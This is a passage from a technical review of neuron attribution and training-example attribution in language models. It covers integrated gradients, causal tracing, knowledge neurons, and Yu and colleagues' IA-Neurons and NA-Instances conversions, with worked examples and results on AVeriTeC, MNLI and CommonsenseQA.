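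Scaling the first neuron from 0 to 1 while the second stays at 1 never changes the output, so the slope is always zero and the first neuron scores 0. By symmetry, the second also scores 0. Scaling both neurons together by a factor α from 0 to 1 gives an output of min(1, 2α). The slope for each neuron is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and zero after that. Each neuron therefore scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output.

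Other paths divide the credit differently. Scaling the first neuron all the way up before the second gives the first neuron all the credit. One can also start with both neurons silent and restore only one, and either neuron alone brings back the whole output.

| Calculation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale or silence one, keep the other at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
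| Scale neuron 1 first, then neuron 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Silence both, then restore one | 1 | 1 |

These differences can reverse a ranking. For example, a third neuron that contributes 0.1 to the output and has no substitute would rank first when the neurons are scaled one at a time, because the other two score 0, but last when they are scaled together, because the other two then score 0.5 each. A score of zero from ablation can therefore mean that a neuron is irrelevant or that another neuron can compensate for its removal. Similarly, leaving out one satirical claim may have no effect when a hundred others remain in the training set.

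The method can also scale the model's input instead of its neurons, as integrated gradients originally did. A later variant called conductance also scales the input, so all the neurons change together in response, but it counts only the part of the gradient that flows through a given neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a model, but notes that recent benchmarks use methods that scale the internal unit itself.

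### Other measures of importance

Ranking neurons by the size of their activation requires no gradients. Dai and colleagues used this ranking as their baseline, with the same filtering across prompts. Silencing the neurons it selected lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.47 percent on average, compared with 29.03 percent for the neurons selected by integrated gradients.

The baseline mostly found neurons that are active whatever the subject. Two facts about different relations shared, on average, 1.92 of their roughly four neurons under the baseline and 0.09 under integrated gradients. The baseline's neurons also had nearly the same average activation on prompts that expressed the fact (2.47) as on random prompts (2.24). *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight scores for sorting neurons into communities,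 and the scores based on activations alone did less than half as well as gradients alone.

Causal tracing damages a model's input and looks for the internal states that are enough to bring back the original answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used it to locate facts. The method runs the model three times, as *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) explains. The first is an ordinary run on a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is", which gives the probability of "Dublin". The second adds random noise to the representation of "Ireland", which lowers that probability. The third keeps the noise but restores the model's state at one token and one layer to its value from the first run. The more the probability recovers, the more important that state is.

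Meng and colleagues found the decisive states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. A "severed" version of the test separates the effect of attention from that of the MLPs by holding the MLP outputs at their damaged values during the restoration. Causal tracing normally restores the whole state at one position. Because that state contains the contributions of many neurons, causal tracing locates a place in the model but doesn't rank individual neurons. It also resembles the last row of the table, where two interchangeable neurons both look essential.

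Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Zeping Yu, not the Haeun Yu of the main comparison), sought a score that needs only one pass through the model. They measure how much a neuron's output vector *v* raises the log-probability of the answer *w* when it joins the state *h* that the model has built up so far:

log *p*(*w* | *h* + *v*) − log *p*(*w* | *h*)

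They calculate both probabilities by applying the model's output layer directly to the intermediate state, as if the remaining layers didn't exist.

An example from their paper shows why the size of a neuron's contribution is a poor guide to its effect on a word's probability. Suppose the model chooses among four words with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first word has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3 to the first word's score and 1 to each of the others raises this probability to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6 to the first and 4 to each of the others has the same effect, because only the differences between the scores matter.

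Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven others that need only one pass. For each score, they silenced the ten highest-ranked MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 21.5 to 9.2 percent with their score. The probability barely changed when they ranked neurons by the length of their output vectors (21.3 percent), and rose slightly when they ranked them by activation size (22.9 percent). They didn't test gradient methods or causal tracing, which they list as a limitation.

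Ranking by the increase in plain probability did almost as well, leaving 10.0 percent, but it selected neurons only from layer 23 upwards, while the log-probability score also selected neurons from as early as layer 17. The two scores differ because each neuron starts from a different intermediate state. The answer's probability is tiny in the earlier layers, so a neuron that doubles it adds little to it.

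Because the score skips the later layers, it also misses neurons that contribute to the answer only by activating other neurons. Yu and Ananiadou call these "query neurons", and call the neurons that contribute directly "value neurons". They find query neurons separately, by checking how closely a neuron's output matches the pattern that activates a value neuron. Silencing 1,000 query neurons per sentence lowered the answer's probability by about 95 percent in both Llama-7B and GPT2-large. Ablation and integrated gradients can include these indirect effects in a single score, because they account for how later layers respond when an earlier neuron changes.

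*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) looks for the neurons behind a concept, such as hate speech, rather than behind a single prediction. It averages the model's final-layer states over many example sentences and feeds the resulting vector back into the model as if it were a word. It silences each neuron in turn and adds up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a list of words representing the concept. This takes one pass per neuron, however many examples go into the average. Because the changes are absolute, a neuron that makes hateful words less likely counts as much as one that makes them more likely.

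In NEAT's strongest result, Kavuri and colleagues silenced 11 GPT2-large neurons that NEAT had linked to male stereotypes. The model's accuracy at choosing the right gender then fell from 98.4 to 5.0 percent for men's biographies and rose from 95.1 to 99.2 percent for women's.

The evidence on hate speech is weaker. Silencing ten neurons reduced the average probability of the correct last word to about 0.000005, but this test used only ten sentences. The last word of a hateful sentence can be any word, so the drop could also mean that the neurons are necessary for predicting any text.

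### How far the rankings agree

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of ranking neurons by their connection to a concept, such as a part of speech. These methods don't explain particular predictions, and their "neurons" are the 768 entries of each layer's hidden state, so the results are only indirect evidence about integrated gradients.

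Probeless takes a neuron's average activation on words that belong to the concept and subtracts its average on all other words. IoU measures the overlap between the words that strongly activate a neuron and the concept's words. Lasso, Ridge and LCA each train a linear classifier to recognise the concept and rank neurons by its weights. They differ in how they penalise large weights. The Gaussian method fits a normal distribution to the activations and selects the most informative neurons one by one.

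Training a new classifier on the selected neurons is a poor way to check the rankings. Even with 100 neurons chosen at random, such a classifier reached an accuracy of 0.92 on parts of speech, compared with 0.98 for the best method. Fan and colleagues therefore measured agreement between methods instead. For a given method, AvgOverlap divides the number of neurons it shares with another method by the number that appear on either list, then averages this ratio over all the other methods. NeuronVote combines all the lists into a consensus ranking, giving more weight to neurons near the top of each list, and then measures a method's overlap with the consensus.

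| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.021 |

These are averages for BERT over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. Only the best pairs of methods, such as Probeless and LCA (66 percent), share over 60 percent of their top neurons, although Fan and colleagues emphasise that figure. Ridge overlapped with any other method by at most 29 percent. For two lists of 50 neurons, even Probeless's average of 0.269 would correspond to only about 21 shared neurons, which is far more than chance but less than half of each list.

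Agreement also doesn't show that a ranking is right. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several nearly identical methods could form a "lobby", and that a method that finds a different but valid set of neurons would score badly.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) found more agreement among methods that do attribute outputs. It compared integrated gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the model layer by layer, and with a consensus selector. When each method selected 30 percent of the units in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, the average overlap, calculated in the same way as Fan and colleagues' ratio, was between 0.63 and 0.68, compared with about 0.18 for two random selections of that size. The consensus selector probably inflates the average, since a consensus tends to overlap with the methods it combines.

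Selectors based on weight or activation size overlapped less in the MLPs (0.44 in Llama and 0.37 in Qwen). The attribution methods selected mostly from early and middle layers, while two of the simpler selectors selected more from later ones. But it is easier for methods to agree on nearly a third of a model than on the top ten neurons, and lists for explaining a single prediction are usually short.

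The methods also locate facts in different layers. Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, while causal tracing pointed to the middle layers of GPT models. Yu and Ananiadou's distinction may explain part of the difference, because neurons in early and middle layers can activate the later ones that contribute directly to the answer. The models differ too, so the method may not be the only cause.

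### Can a neuron store a fact?

Dai and colleagues interpret the neurons they identified as the place where BERT stores facts. As evidence, they report that the two neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence about a trip to the capital (an average activation of 6.36) and weakly to one that called Dublin an iconic destination (1.27). The neurons therefore seem to respond to more than the names "Dublin" and "Ireland". But both of the sentences that activated them most contain the word "capital", so these examples don't show whether the neurons respond to the fact or to the word.

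Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they have several uses, some of them unrelated. Some researchers therefore prefer to attribute predictions to the features that sparse autoencoders learn from activations, because these features tend to be easier to interpret. Fan and colleagues point out that methods such as Probeless can't identify neurons with multiple functions. Even a neuron with a recognisable theme could contribute to many different answers. In GPT2-large, for example, Yu and Ananiadou found one that promotes countries including Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland.

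A neuron's attribution score for one input doesn't show what else the neuron does. The same neuron might rank highly for the golden-tickets verdict because it responds to jokes, and for a verdict about taxes because it responds to large numbers.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object to the storage interpretation. They applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar, using sentences in which BERT must choose between words like "this" and "these". The procedure found neurons for grammar as readily as for facts, and in the same top layers. Neuron 2096 in layer 10 was important for "this" and "that", and neuron 1094 in layer 9 for "these" and "those".

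Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which can also describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the plural itself, and that MLPs hold "token expression patterns", not knowledge. They also report that silencing the neurons changed BERT's choice in at most 5.2 percent of cases. They cite an earlier evaluation of factual edits in which manipulating knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

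The small number of changed choices is weaker evidence than it seems. Lowering a probability of 0.9 by 29 percent, the average effect in Dai and colleagues' experiments, leaves it at 0.64, so the model would still choose the same answer. Dai and colleagues had also acknowledged that knowledge spread over more neurons would require manipulating more of them. Yu and Ananiadou's experiments support this, although they weren't a response to Niu and colleagues. Silencing 300 neurons chosen for each sentence lowered the correct answer's probability by more than 99 percent in both models, while silencing 300 random ones had almost no effect. However, 200 of the 300 chosen neurons were in attention, which fits Niu and colleagues' view that MLPs are only part of the mechanism.

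The grammar results also don't rule out that MLPs store facts, since the same weights could store both grammar and facts. Much of the dispute is about what should count as knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect a model that knows Ottawa is Canada's capital to answer correctly whether it is asked for the capital or the country, and a model that knows dentists treat toothache to know that they treat tooth pain. Attribution doesn't require such knowledge, because a neuron can be important to the "refuted" verdict even if it has learned only to associate certain words with false claims. Niu and colleagues' objection therefore weakens the claim that the neuron contains the reason for a verdict more than it weakens the ranking.

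### What attention contributes

Yu and Ananiadou extended the idea of a neuron to attention. Each attention layer has several heads that work independently, and a head's output can also be written as a weighted sum of vectors, so they could use the same score for attention and MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, the attention neurons' scores for facts about languages added up to 6.7, compared with 2.5 for the MLP neurons. For facts about numbers, the totals were 2.4 for attention and 6.5 for the MLPs.

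Some heads also appeared to specialise. In Llama-7B, silencing the 1 percent of heads most important for one type of fact lowered the probability of correct answers by 48.2 percent for that type, but by only 8.7 percent for unrelated types. In GPT2-large, the reductions were 53.3 and 9.5 percent.

Niu and colleagues also question the view that MLPs recall a fact and attention then copies it to the output in a separate stage. When they repeated causal tracing on examples that test grammar, they could not tell the two stages apart, and many factual examples didn't show distinct stages either.

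Yu and colleagues rank MLP neurons and leave out attention weights. If a fact-checking model learned during fine-tuning to look for evidence such as a mention of April Fool's Day, some of what it learned may be in those weights.

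## How results of one kind are converted into the other

Yu and colleagues use two rules to convert results between instance attribution and neuron attribution. IA-Neurons produces a list of neurons from the influential training examples, and NA-Instances produces a ranking of training examples from the important neurons.

### IA-Neurons

For one test prediction, IA-Neurons has three steps:

1. Score every training example by instance attribution and keep the *r* most influential.
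2. Run neuron attribution on each of those examples and keep only its most important neuron.
3. Return the resulting list of *r* neurons.

Yu and colleagues call the result IF-Neurons when step 1 uses influence functions and GS-Neurons when it uses gradient similarity. For the golden-tickets claim, step 2 runs on the magazine-cover hoax and the other influential claims, not on the golden-tickets claim itself. A neuron is listed because the finished model depends on it for one of those other claims.

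Their introduction describes IA-Neurons slightly differently, as the neurons with the highest activation. The formal definition instead uses the neuron attribution method, which did far better than ranking by activation in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

The number *r* sets both how many training examples IA-Neurons uses and how many neurons it returns. To return the 100 neurons that Yu and colleagues silence in one test, it must use the 100 most influential examples. That is nearly 4 percent of the 2,768 AVeriTeC training examples, and the hundredth may have had little influence.

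Keeping one neuron per example also discards a lot. Suppose the test prediction depends on neurons n1, n2 and n3, and the three most influential examples have these lists, in order of importance: n1, n2, n3; n1, n2, n5; and n4, n2, n1. IA-Neurons returns n1, n1 and n4. It misses n2, although n2 is on every list, because n2 never comes first. The converted list then shares one neuron with the test prediction's list, out of four different neurons on the two lists together. With two neurons per example, the converted list would be n1, n2 and n4, and would share two out of four. So the measured overlap can double because of a choice that has nothing to do with which training examples were influential. (Yu and colleagues don't discuss this choice.)

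### NA-Instances

NA-Instances goes the other way:

1. Run neuron attribution on the test input and keep its *r* most important neurons.
2. Do the same for every training example, keeping the neurons' scores as well.
3. Score each training example by the important neurons it shares with the test input.
4. Rank the training examples by this score.

The score in step 3 is Discounted Cumulative Neuron Similarity (DCNS). For a training example *t*, it is

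DCNS(*t*) = Σ*ₘ* (2^*sₘ* − 1) / log₂(*m* + 1)

where *m* is a neuron's rank on the training example's list and *sₘ* is its attribution score there. The sum includes only those ranks whose neuron is also on the test input's list.

Yu and colleagues adapted the formula from discounted cumulative gain, a measure of how good a page of search results is. People grade each result, for example from 0 (useless) to 3 (excellent). The formula raises 2 to the power of the grade and subtracts 1, which turns grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into values of 0, 1, 3 and 7. One excellent result is therefore worth more than two fair ones, which are graded 2. The formula then divides each value by a logarithm that increases down the page, so that lower results count for less. The divisor is 1 for the first result, 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third.

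Suppose that, in the earlier gradient similarity example with training claims A and B, neuron attribution identifies n1, n2 and n3 as the test claim's important neurons.

| Training claim | Neurons in order, with scores | Shared with the test claim | DCNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n1 (0.9), n4 (0.5), n2 (0.4) | n1, n2 | 1.026 |
| B | n4 (0.9), n5 (0.8), n1 (0.7) | n1 | 0.312 |

For A, neuron n1 ranks first and contributes (2^0.9 − 1)/1 = 0.866. n4 contributes nothing because it isn't in the test claim's list. n2 ranks third and contributes (2^0.4 − 1)/2 = 0.160. B shares only n1 with the test claim. There, n1 ranks third and contributes (2^0.7 − 1)/2 = 0.312.

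NA-Instances therefore ranks A well above B, whereas gradient similarity gave B ten times A's score. The example is constructed, so it shows only that the order can reverse, not that this is common. If A and B swapped their lists of neurons, both methods would rank B above A.

### How the formula behaves with attribution scores

Discounted cumulative gain suits search results better than neurons, for reasons that Yu and colleagues don't discuss. In a search evaluation, the rank comes from the search engine and the grade comes from a person, so the formula can give a higher total to an engine that puts the best results first. In DCNS, the rank and the score both come from neuron attribution, and the rank is just the order of the scores. A low score therefore reduces a neuron's contribution twice, directly and through its rank.

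The exponent probably has very little effect. It matters for grades that go up to 3, but an attribution score is roughly a change in probability, and most neurons will have scores far below 1. In that range 2^*s* − 1 is almost proportional to *s*. At the same rank, a neuron with a score of 0.02 contributes 2.007 times as much as one with a score of 0.01, so the formula could just as well use the scores directly.

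DCNS also doesn't account for how important each neuron on the list is to the test prediction. Suppose the golden-tickets verdict depends almost entirely on n3 and far less on n1 and n2. A still scores 1.026, even though n3 isn't among its important neurons. A third claim with n3 in third place and a score of 0.7 would get 0.312, like B, and would rank below A even though it shares the most important neuron.

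Finally, the formula does not normalise attribution scores. Halving all of A's scores would leave their order unchanged but reduce its DCNS from 1.026 to 0.440. Training examples with large attribution scores could therefore rank highly for many test inputs, as examples with high loss do under gradient similarity.

How much these details matter depends partly on *r*, which Yu and colleagues don't report for NA-Instances. With short lists, many training examples would share no neurons with the test input and so tie at zero.

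### Similarity and influence

The reversal between A and B has a simple cause. Yeh and colleagues show that influence functions, TracIn and related scores all split into three factors:

influence = (loss term for the training example) × (similarity) × (loss term for the test example)

The loss terms measure how strongly the loss responds to a change in the model's output. B scored highly on gradient similarity because the model still made a large error on it. NA-Instances has no equivalent of these terms. It keeps only a kind of similarity, and A is more similar to the test claim than B is.

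Normalising the gradients also put A ahead of B, so neurons aren't needed to produce this reversal. When NA-Instances and gradient similarity choose different training examples, the reason may therefore be that one measures similarity and the other measures influence, rather than that one uses neurons. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest correlation between similarity rankings and gradient rankings, although both were forms of instance attribution. Some disagreement would be expected, then, even if neuron attribution and instance attribution were entirely consistent. Yu and colleagues don't separate these two explanations, which they could have done by also comparing NA-Instances with a ranking by hidden-state similarity.

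NA-Instances compares how the finished model processes two inputs, so it also doesn't estimate what would happen if a training example were missing. It could give the top score for the golden-tickets verdict to a claim published after training ended, which can't have influenced the model. One can compute a gradient product for a new claim too, but that number still has a causal meaning, because it estimates what training on the claim would do.

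For the same reason, the training examples at the bottom of an NA-Instances ranking, which have the lowest DCNS, just share few or no important neurons with the test input. They don't necessarily push the model away from its prediction, as examples with strongly negative influence do at the bottom of an influence ranking.

Similarity may still be a useful guide to influence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed, but their removal tests were fairly encouraging. On movie reviews, removing the 500 training examples closest to the test input lowered the predicted probability by 0.540, compared with 0.526 for the top 500 from influence functions and 0.021 for random ones. However, they measured closeness by hidden states. Yu and colleagues don't run the equivalent test for NA-Instances, which would be to remove the examples it selects and retrain the model.

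Measures of similarity also vary in quality. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) tested how well several of them explain predictions through training examples. One test checked whether a measure depends on the trained model at all, and two others checked whether its explanations are plausible given the classes of the examples. Some measures failed these minimal requirements, and the cosine between gradients did best. It would be useful to know how NA-Instances, a newer measure, does on the same tests.

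Polysemantic neurons may also distort the comparison. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025), which selects training data by comparing activations, reports that polysemantic neurons can make raw activations a poor measure of similarity. It compares the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. NA-Instances is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because its attribution scores leave out neurons that are active but don't affect the answer, though two claims could still share n1 for unrelated reasons.

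### Why IA-Neurons can't give an independent second opinion

Agreement between two measurements is stronger evidence if they could have gone wrong in different ways. IA-Neurons and neuron attribution don't meet this condition, because both use integrated gradients to choose neurons. In IA-Neurons, instance attribution only determines which inputs integrated gradients is run on.

Suppose one neuron is the most important for 80 percent of AVeriTeC claims, perhaps because it raises the probability of "refuted" whatever the claim is about. Neuron attribution would probably list it for the golden-tickets claim. IA-Neurons would almost certainly list it too, since the chance that none of ten randomly chosen claims has it as the top neuron is about one in ten million. The two lists would overlap even if the instance attribution scores were random. If integrated gradients overrated that neuron, both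 lists would contain the same mistake.

A suitable baseline would use the top neurons of random training examples instead of influential ones. Only an overlap above that baseline would be evidence that instance attribution had found something relevant. Yu and colleagues' neuron tests use randomly chosen neurons as the baseline, which is much easier to beat. They don't raise this objection.

A low overlap would be easier to interpret in one respect, because the shared method tends to increase agreement. It would suggest that the model uses different neurons for the influential examples than for the test input. But the rule of one neuron per example could also cause a low overlap, as in the case of n2.

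### Different parts of the model

Yu and colleagues computed influence from the weights of the classification layer and neuron scores from the activations of MLP neurons. They call the former the "MLP classification layer", which obscures this difference. That layer sits on top of the transformer and contains none of the MLP neurons that neuron attribution ranks.

The classification layer is also tiny. OPT-125m, the smallest of the three models, has about 125 million weights, but its classification layer has only 3,072 if it is a single matrix that turns a hidden state of 768 numbers into scores for four verdicts. Instance attribution therefore measured each training claim's effect on a few thousand weights, while neuron attribution covered units in the layers below.

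IA-Neurons identifies neurons that the model now uses for the influential examples, which are easy to mistake for the neurons that those examples trained. The two aren't necessarily the same. The output of an MLP is the sum of *aᵢvᵢ*, so the gradient of an example's loss with respect to *vᵢ* is *aᵢg*, where *g* is the gradient at the MLP's output. IA-Neurons doesn't calculate these gradients. An example changes a neuron's output vector only if the neuron is active and the model makes an error. For claim A, n1 is very important, but the error is only 0.02. All else being equal, one more training step on A would change n1's output vector a thirtieth as much as a step on B, where the error is 0.6. A might still have shaped n1 earlier in training, when the error was larger.

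Yu and colleagues justify using only the classification layer by citing a correlation that held among late layers, but newer evidence suggests that it doesn't extend to the rest of the model. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) fine-tuned four language models on data that included wrong labels and computed influence scores separately for different layers. The layers fell into early, middle and late groups, and scores agreed within a group but correlated only weakly between groups.

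To find out which layers gave the best scores, Vitel and Chhabra removed the 30 percent of training examples with the lowest influence and retrained the models. The classification layer generally did worst when they averaged its scores over many validation examples. On the largest model, Mistral 7B, the best layers gave accuracy 10 to 15 percent higher than the worst. For the larger models, the best scores usually came from early and middle attention layers rather than from the word embeddings that Yeh and colleagues had recommended. The cancellation ratio, which Yeh and colleagues used to argue against late layers, had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining.

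The classification layer improved greatly when Vitel and Chhabra replaced averaging with voting. Their method gave votes to the training examples that ranked lowest for each validation example, so a few huge scores couldn't dominate. With TracIn on Mistral 7B, the classification layer rose from twelfth place to joint first. Voting wouldn't improve an explanation of one prediction from one layer, because converting a single ranking's scores to votes doesn't change its order.

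Their results are also limited, because finding wrong labels is a different task from explaining a prediction, and on Llama-3.2 1B no influence method beat removing examples at random. They compared only groups of attention layers, so the experiments don't show how well MLP weights would work. The experiments do show that the choice of layer can change which training examples appear influential. In a later summary of her work with Yu, Augenstein warns that applying attribution methods to only some of a model's parameters can produce "unintuitive or contradictory findings".

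### What the conversions are good for

Yu and colleagues' conversions make a first comparison possible, and both take little computation and require no retraining. At the speed of Dai and colleagues' method, about 1.5 seconds per prompt, finding the neurons for all 2,768 AVeriTeC examples would take a little over an hour, though longer inputs and larger models would take more time. An open-source version of the method, *knowledge neurons*, takes about a day on one good graphics processor to find and test the neurons for Dai and colleagues' whole dataset of facts. NA-Instances can reuse the training examples' lists of neurons for every new test input.

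NA-Instances also makes neuron attribution easier to interpret. "Neuron 2141 in layer 9" means nothing to most people, but they can read ten training claims that depend on the same neurons and check whether they are all hoaxes. The method can find well-learned examples like A, which unnormalised gradient methods tend to miss because the model's loss on them is low. Someone who wants to know what the model treats as similar to the golden-tickets claim may find A more useful than B, even if B has more influence.

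IA-Neurons also tests whether the model uses the same neurons for a prediction as for the training examples that influenced it. This is worth testing because the neurons could differ, and that would be hard to guess from either list alone.

### What a fairer conversion would hold fixed

In a fairer comparison, the two methods would differ only in whether they score training examples or neurons. Both would explain the same number, such as the log-probability of "refuted" for the golden-tickets claim. They would also use the same trained model, cover the same layers, and estimate the effect of the same kind of change, such as a removal.

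Two of the linear methods that Zhang and colleagues describe can explain the same output in terms of removals. Datamodels estimate the effect of removing training examples, and COAR estimates the effect of silencing components. But datamodels require training many models on different subsets of the data, and their scores average over those models, while COAR explains a single model.

This pair still wouldn't connect particular examples with particular neurons. The most direct way to connect them would be to leave out a training example, fine-tune again from the same starting weights with the same random seed, and rerun neuron attribution on the same test input. The change in each neuron's score would show how the example affected the model's use of that neuron for that prediction. Doing this for every example would take thousands of training runs, so later work estimates influence on internal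 units from gradients.

Some controls that need less compute would help show how much of any overlap, or lack of it, comes from Yu and colleagues' conversions: computing gradient similarity from the MLP weights, running IA-Neurons on random training examples, and comparing NA-Instances with ordinary retrieval by hidden states.

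## How far the two kinds of attribution overlap

Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of attribution on three language models and three tasks, and found that the overlap depended on the direction of the conversion. Instance attribution and NA-Instances mostly selected different training examples, but neuron attribution also selected most of the neurons that IA-Neurons did.

### The models and the tasks

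Yu and colleagues used OPT-125m, Pythia-410m and BLOOM-560m, whose names give their approximate size in millions of weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on 2,768 claims from AVeriTeC, on 10,000 sentence pairs sampled from MNLI's 393,000, and on 8,767 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. MNLI's labels are entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. For CommonsenseQA, the model scores each of five answers, and training raises the score of the correct one. The researchers gave the models no outside source of facts for these questions because they wanted the answers to come from parametric knowledge.

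The fine-tuned models were only moderately accurate. They got 70 to 72 percent of the AVeriTeC test claims right, 63 to 72 percent of the MNLI pairs and 44 to 53 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions, where guessing would get 20 percent. Many of the predictions in the comparison were therefore wrong, and an explanation may look odd just because the prediction was a mistake.

### Shared training examples

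Yu and colleagues compared the first 10 percent of the examples each method chose. Influence functions and gradient similarity shared more than 80 percent of these examples, which is unsurprising because the two methods differ only in the curvature term. NA-Instances shared fewer than 20 percent of its examples with either of them.

Whether 20 percent is low depends on the overlap expected by chance. Two random tenths of a training set share, on average, a tenth of their members. For MNLI, that is 100 examples out of 1,000, and the number would rarely differ from 100 by more than about 20. An overlap just under 20 percent would be nearly twice the chance level, too large to be explained by chance. But "fewer than 20 percent" is only an upper limit, so the overlap could also be at the chance level of 10 percent.

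Yu and colleagues add that the overlap amounts to "roughly under 2 influential instances". That doesn't fit a tenth of any of the training sets, but it does fit a list of ten. The chance level for lists of ten is completely different:

| Training set | Shared by two random lists of ten | Shared by two random tenths | 20 percent of a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 0.036 | 28 | 55 |
| MNLI | 0.010 | 100 | 200 |
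| CommonsenseQA | 0.011 | 88 | 175 |

We can't tell from the 10 percent overlap that Yu and colleagues report on MNLI whether the methods agree a little or not at all, because it is unclear whether they compared lists of ten examples or lists containing a tenth of the training set. An average overlap of 10 percent would be a hundred times what chance predicts for the ten-example lists, but exactly what chance predicts for the longer ones.

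Yu and colleagues say they compared the same sets of examples that they used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to require one set per method for the whole test set, but attribution produces a separate ranking for each test input. They don't explain how they combined these rankings, and combining them can hide disagreement. Suppose influence functions chose the magazine-cover hoax for the golden-tickets claim and a story about taxes for a claim about the budget, while NA-Instances made the opposite choices. The combined sets would be identical even though the methods disagreed about both claims.

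The overlap is small on any of these interpretations, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found little agreement between gradient methods and plain retrieval.

### How often the same examples recur

Yu and colleagues also took the ten most influential training examples for every test input and counted how many different examples appeared among them.

| Dataset | Model | NA-Instances | Influence functions | Gradient similarity |
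|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | OPT-125m | 427 | 221 | 209 |
| AVeriTeC | Pythia-410m | 407 | 108 | 106 |
| AVeriTeC | BLOOM-560m | 246 | 43 | 43 |
| MNLI | OPT-125m | 795 | 588 | 569 |
| MNLI | Pythia-410m | 785 | 102 | 102 |
| MNLI | BLOOM-560m | 1,776 | 30 | 30 |
| CommonsenseQA | OPT-125m | 325 | 2,017 | 1,897 |
| CommonsenseQA | Pythia-410m | 74 | 700 | 700 |
| CommonsenseQA | BLOOM-560m | 324 | 263 | 263 |

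With BLOOM on MNLI, influence functions drew every list from the same 30 of the 10,000 training pairs, so each of those pairs appears on a third of the lists on average. Each pair chosen by NA-Instances appears on about one list in 178 on average. At least 1,746 of the pairs that NA-Instances chose never appear on an influence-function list, so the two methods could hardly overlap much here.

MNLI has three labels, so the count of 30 is what we would expect if the label alone determined the top ten. AVeriTeC has four labels, and BLOOM's count there is 43, close to the 40 we would expect by the same reasoning. With the last-layer formula, this could happen if BLOOM's hidden states are all about equally similar to one another. The order would then depend on the error product, which is determined mostly by the label.

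This is only a possible explanation, because Yu and colleagues don't report which examples recurred for which labels. If it is right, BLOOM's list for the golden-tickets claim would be nearly the same as its list for every other claim it labels "refuted", so readers could learn something about the label from it but almost nothing about the claim.

On CommonsenseQA, the pattern reverses for two of the three models. For OPT, influence functions found 2,017 different examples and NA-Instances only 325. Yu and colleagues treat the whole dataset as an exception, although NA-Instances still found more examples for BLOOM (324 against 263). They suggest that most training questions share few neurons with the test questions, because the test questions cover only 725 concepts and the training questions 2,099. This could explain why NA-Instances repeatedly selected the same examples, but not why influence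 functions selected a much more varied set than they did on the other tasks.

The design of the task may explain that. The model scores five answers to each question, and if the loss turns those scores into probabilities with a softmax, as is usual, the errors on the five answers add up to zero. Whatever the five hidden states have in common then cancels out of the gradient, leaving only their differences. On MNLI and AVeriTeC, each input has a single hidden state, so nothing cancels.

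Yu and colleagues also observe that the number of unique influential examples falls as the models get larger. For influence functions it falls on all three datasets, for instance from 588 to 102 to 30 on MNLI. NA-Instances doesn't follow the trend, since its highest count on MNLI came from the largest model. The comparison also can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models, because there is only one model of each size, and each comes from a different family with different pretraining data. According to Yu and colleagues, OPT was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large text collection, Pythia on the version with duplicates, and BLOOM on multilingual scientific text. Comparing several sizes of Pythia would be a cleaner test, because the models in that family were trained in the same way.

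### How varied the chosen examples are

A method can choose many distinct examples that resemble each other, so a high count doesn't guarantee variety. For OPT-125m, Yu and colleagues measured how varied the examples at the top and bottom of each ranking were. They computed the cosine similarity between the examples' hidden states (lower means more varied), the average loss, the number of different tokens and the average length. The table omits gradient similarity because its values were close to those of influence functions.

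| Examples | AVeriTeC: cosine | Loss | Tokens | MNLI: cosine | Loss | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.300 | 0.2 | 6,977 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 6,950 |
| Influence functions, most influential | 0.266 | 0.3 | 7,720 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 6,355 |
| NA-Instances, most influential | 0.388 | 0.2 | 6,776 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 6,881 |
| Influence functions, least influential | 0.279 | 1.1 | 8,197 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 6,838 |
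| NA-Instances, least influential | 0.245 | 0.2 | 7,978 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 6,901 |

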